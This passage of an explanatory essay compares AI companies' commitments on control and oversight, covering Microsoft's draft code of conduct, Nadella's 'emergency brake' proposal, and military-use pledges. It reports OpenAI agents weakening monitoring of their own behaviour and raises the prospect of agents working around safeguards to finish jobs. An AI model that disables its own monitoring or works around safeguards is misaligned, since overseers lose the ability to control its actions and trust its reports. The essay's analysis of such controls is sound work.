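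The second requirement addresses the known problem that an agent trained to finish its task may treat a safeguard as an obstacle. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes the draft's rules for this. A model must fail at a job if it can finish it only by seriously violating the code. Before working alone, it must agree on a stopping condition, and it needs fresh permission to continue past that point. It must give no authority to instructions in files, web pages or messages from other AI systems, and it must show people any lasting change before making it. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) notes that agents to which the model delegates work must keep to limits at least as strict and obey orders to shut down.

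For the benefits agency, the most useful of these rules is probably the one on lasting changes. An agent about to suspend a thousand payments would have to show somebody the list. But it could do so without waiting for approval, and the draft's chain of command ranks the agency's policies second only to the code itself. If those policies told the agent to go ahead unless someone objected, the official would still be on the loop.

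The code is also narrow, covering MAI models but not the models from other developers that Microsoft hosts, so two features of the same product could follow different rules. Hennis points out that Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and does not yet use it in training. A revised version, due around the end of the year, is meant to guide models from 2027. The code fits the company's wider aim, which Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes as advanced AI "within limits", without high degrees of autonomy.

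Nadella puts less faith in the model's behaviour. In an article on X on 10 October, he wrote that an authorised person "should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task", and compared this to an emergency brake. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) sets out his reasoning. He argues that companies let a model take critical actions even though they cannot trace its behaviour to its training data or weights. They should therefore treat it like a powerful employee who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control, and keep the limits on what it can do outside the model. No model should check its own work, and every significant action should leave a record that nobody can tamper with. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) emphasises his point that companies should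 not simply accept a developer's assurances.

Microsoft sells software for managing agents, so Nadella has a commercial interest in this advice, but it is sound. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring of their own behaviour, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A rule against resisting control may not prevent this, because an agent that believes it has permission would not see its actions as resistance, whereas a technical control that the agent cannot bypass would work regardless of what it believed.

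Being able to stop an agent also helps only if someone notices the problem in time. Suppose the agency's agent misreads payroll data and suspends a hundred claims a minute. If an official takes ten minutes to spot the mistake, a thousand people will have lost their payments before she stops it. For actions like these, the agency would do better to make the agent wait for approval, or at least to cap how many claims it can suspend in an hour.

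### Four questions to ask of a promise

These commitments are easier to compare if we ask whether each one is binding, who can change it, whether the company can detect a breach, and whether the company has kept it under pressure.

| Commitment | Binding? | Who can change it? | Can the company see a breach? | Has it held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2018 pledge | No | Google | Usually, for its own projects | For more than six years, then Google dropped it |
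| Google's 2026 Pentagon terms | Weakly, since Google has no veto | Google and the Pentagon together | Doubtful on classified networks | No public test yet |
| Anthropic's two military limits | Yes, in its earlier contracts | Anthropic and the Pentagon together | No | Yes, at the cost of the Pentagon's business |
| OpenAI's weapons clause | Yes, where another rule already requires human control | The Pentagon, if its policy changes | Partly, through the cloud | No public test yet |
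| Civil usage policies | On customers | The developer | Rarely | Hard to tell |
| Microsoft's draft code | No | Microsoft | Partly, by testing its models | Not yet in use |

A clear promise can be stronger than a vague one that is legally binding. Google's 2018 pledge had no legal force, but it was clear enough for employees and journalists to notice when the company abandoned it. The sentence in its 2026 contract may be legally binding, but "appropriate" human oversight is such a vague standard that the Pentagon could do a great deal before anyone could show that oversight had fallen short.

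A company's oversight is weaker if it can't both see a breach and act on it. Microsoft could withdraw services from the Israeli unit, but it learned why it should from a newspaper. Journalists are less likely to find out about a breach on a classified network. Google staff with security clearances might notice misuse, but they could not lawfully publish what they had seen, and the company has agreed that it cannot veto a lawful operation.

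Only a few of these promises have come under serious pressure, with different results. Anthropic kept its two limits when the government threatened its business. Google faced no such threat but gave up its pledge when competitors were moving into military work and it wanted to do the same. This may be partly because Anthropic's leaders are more principled, but the two companies were also in different positions. Anthropic had made safety a large part of its reputation and would have lost customers and staff by giving way. A promise is safer when breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it, and that can change in a year.

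Pressure on Microsoft's code will probably come from customers. A model that follows the code will sometimes stop and report that it could not finish. If a rival's agent finishes the same job by working around a safeguard, a customer who sees only the results will think the rival's agent is better. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters it was time for the laboratories to coordinate on control. Without that coordination, Microsoft would have to lose some sales or allow more exceptions in the next draft.
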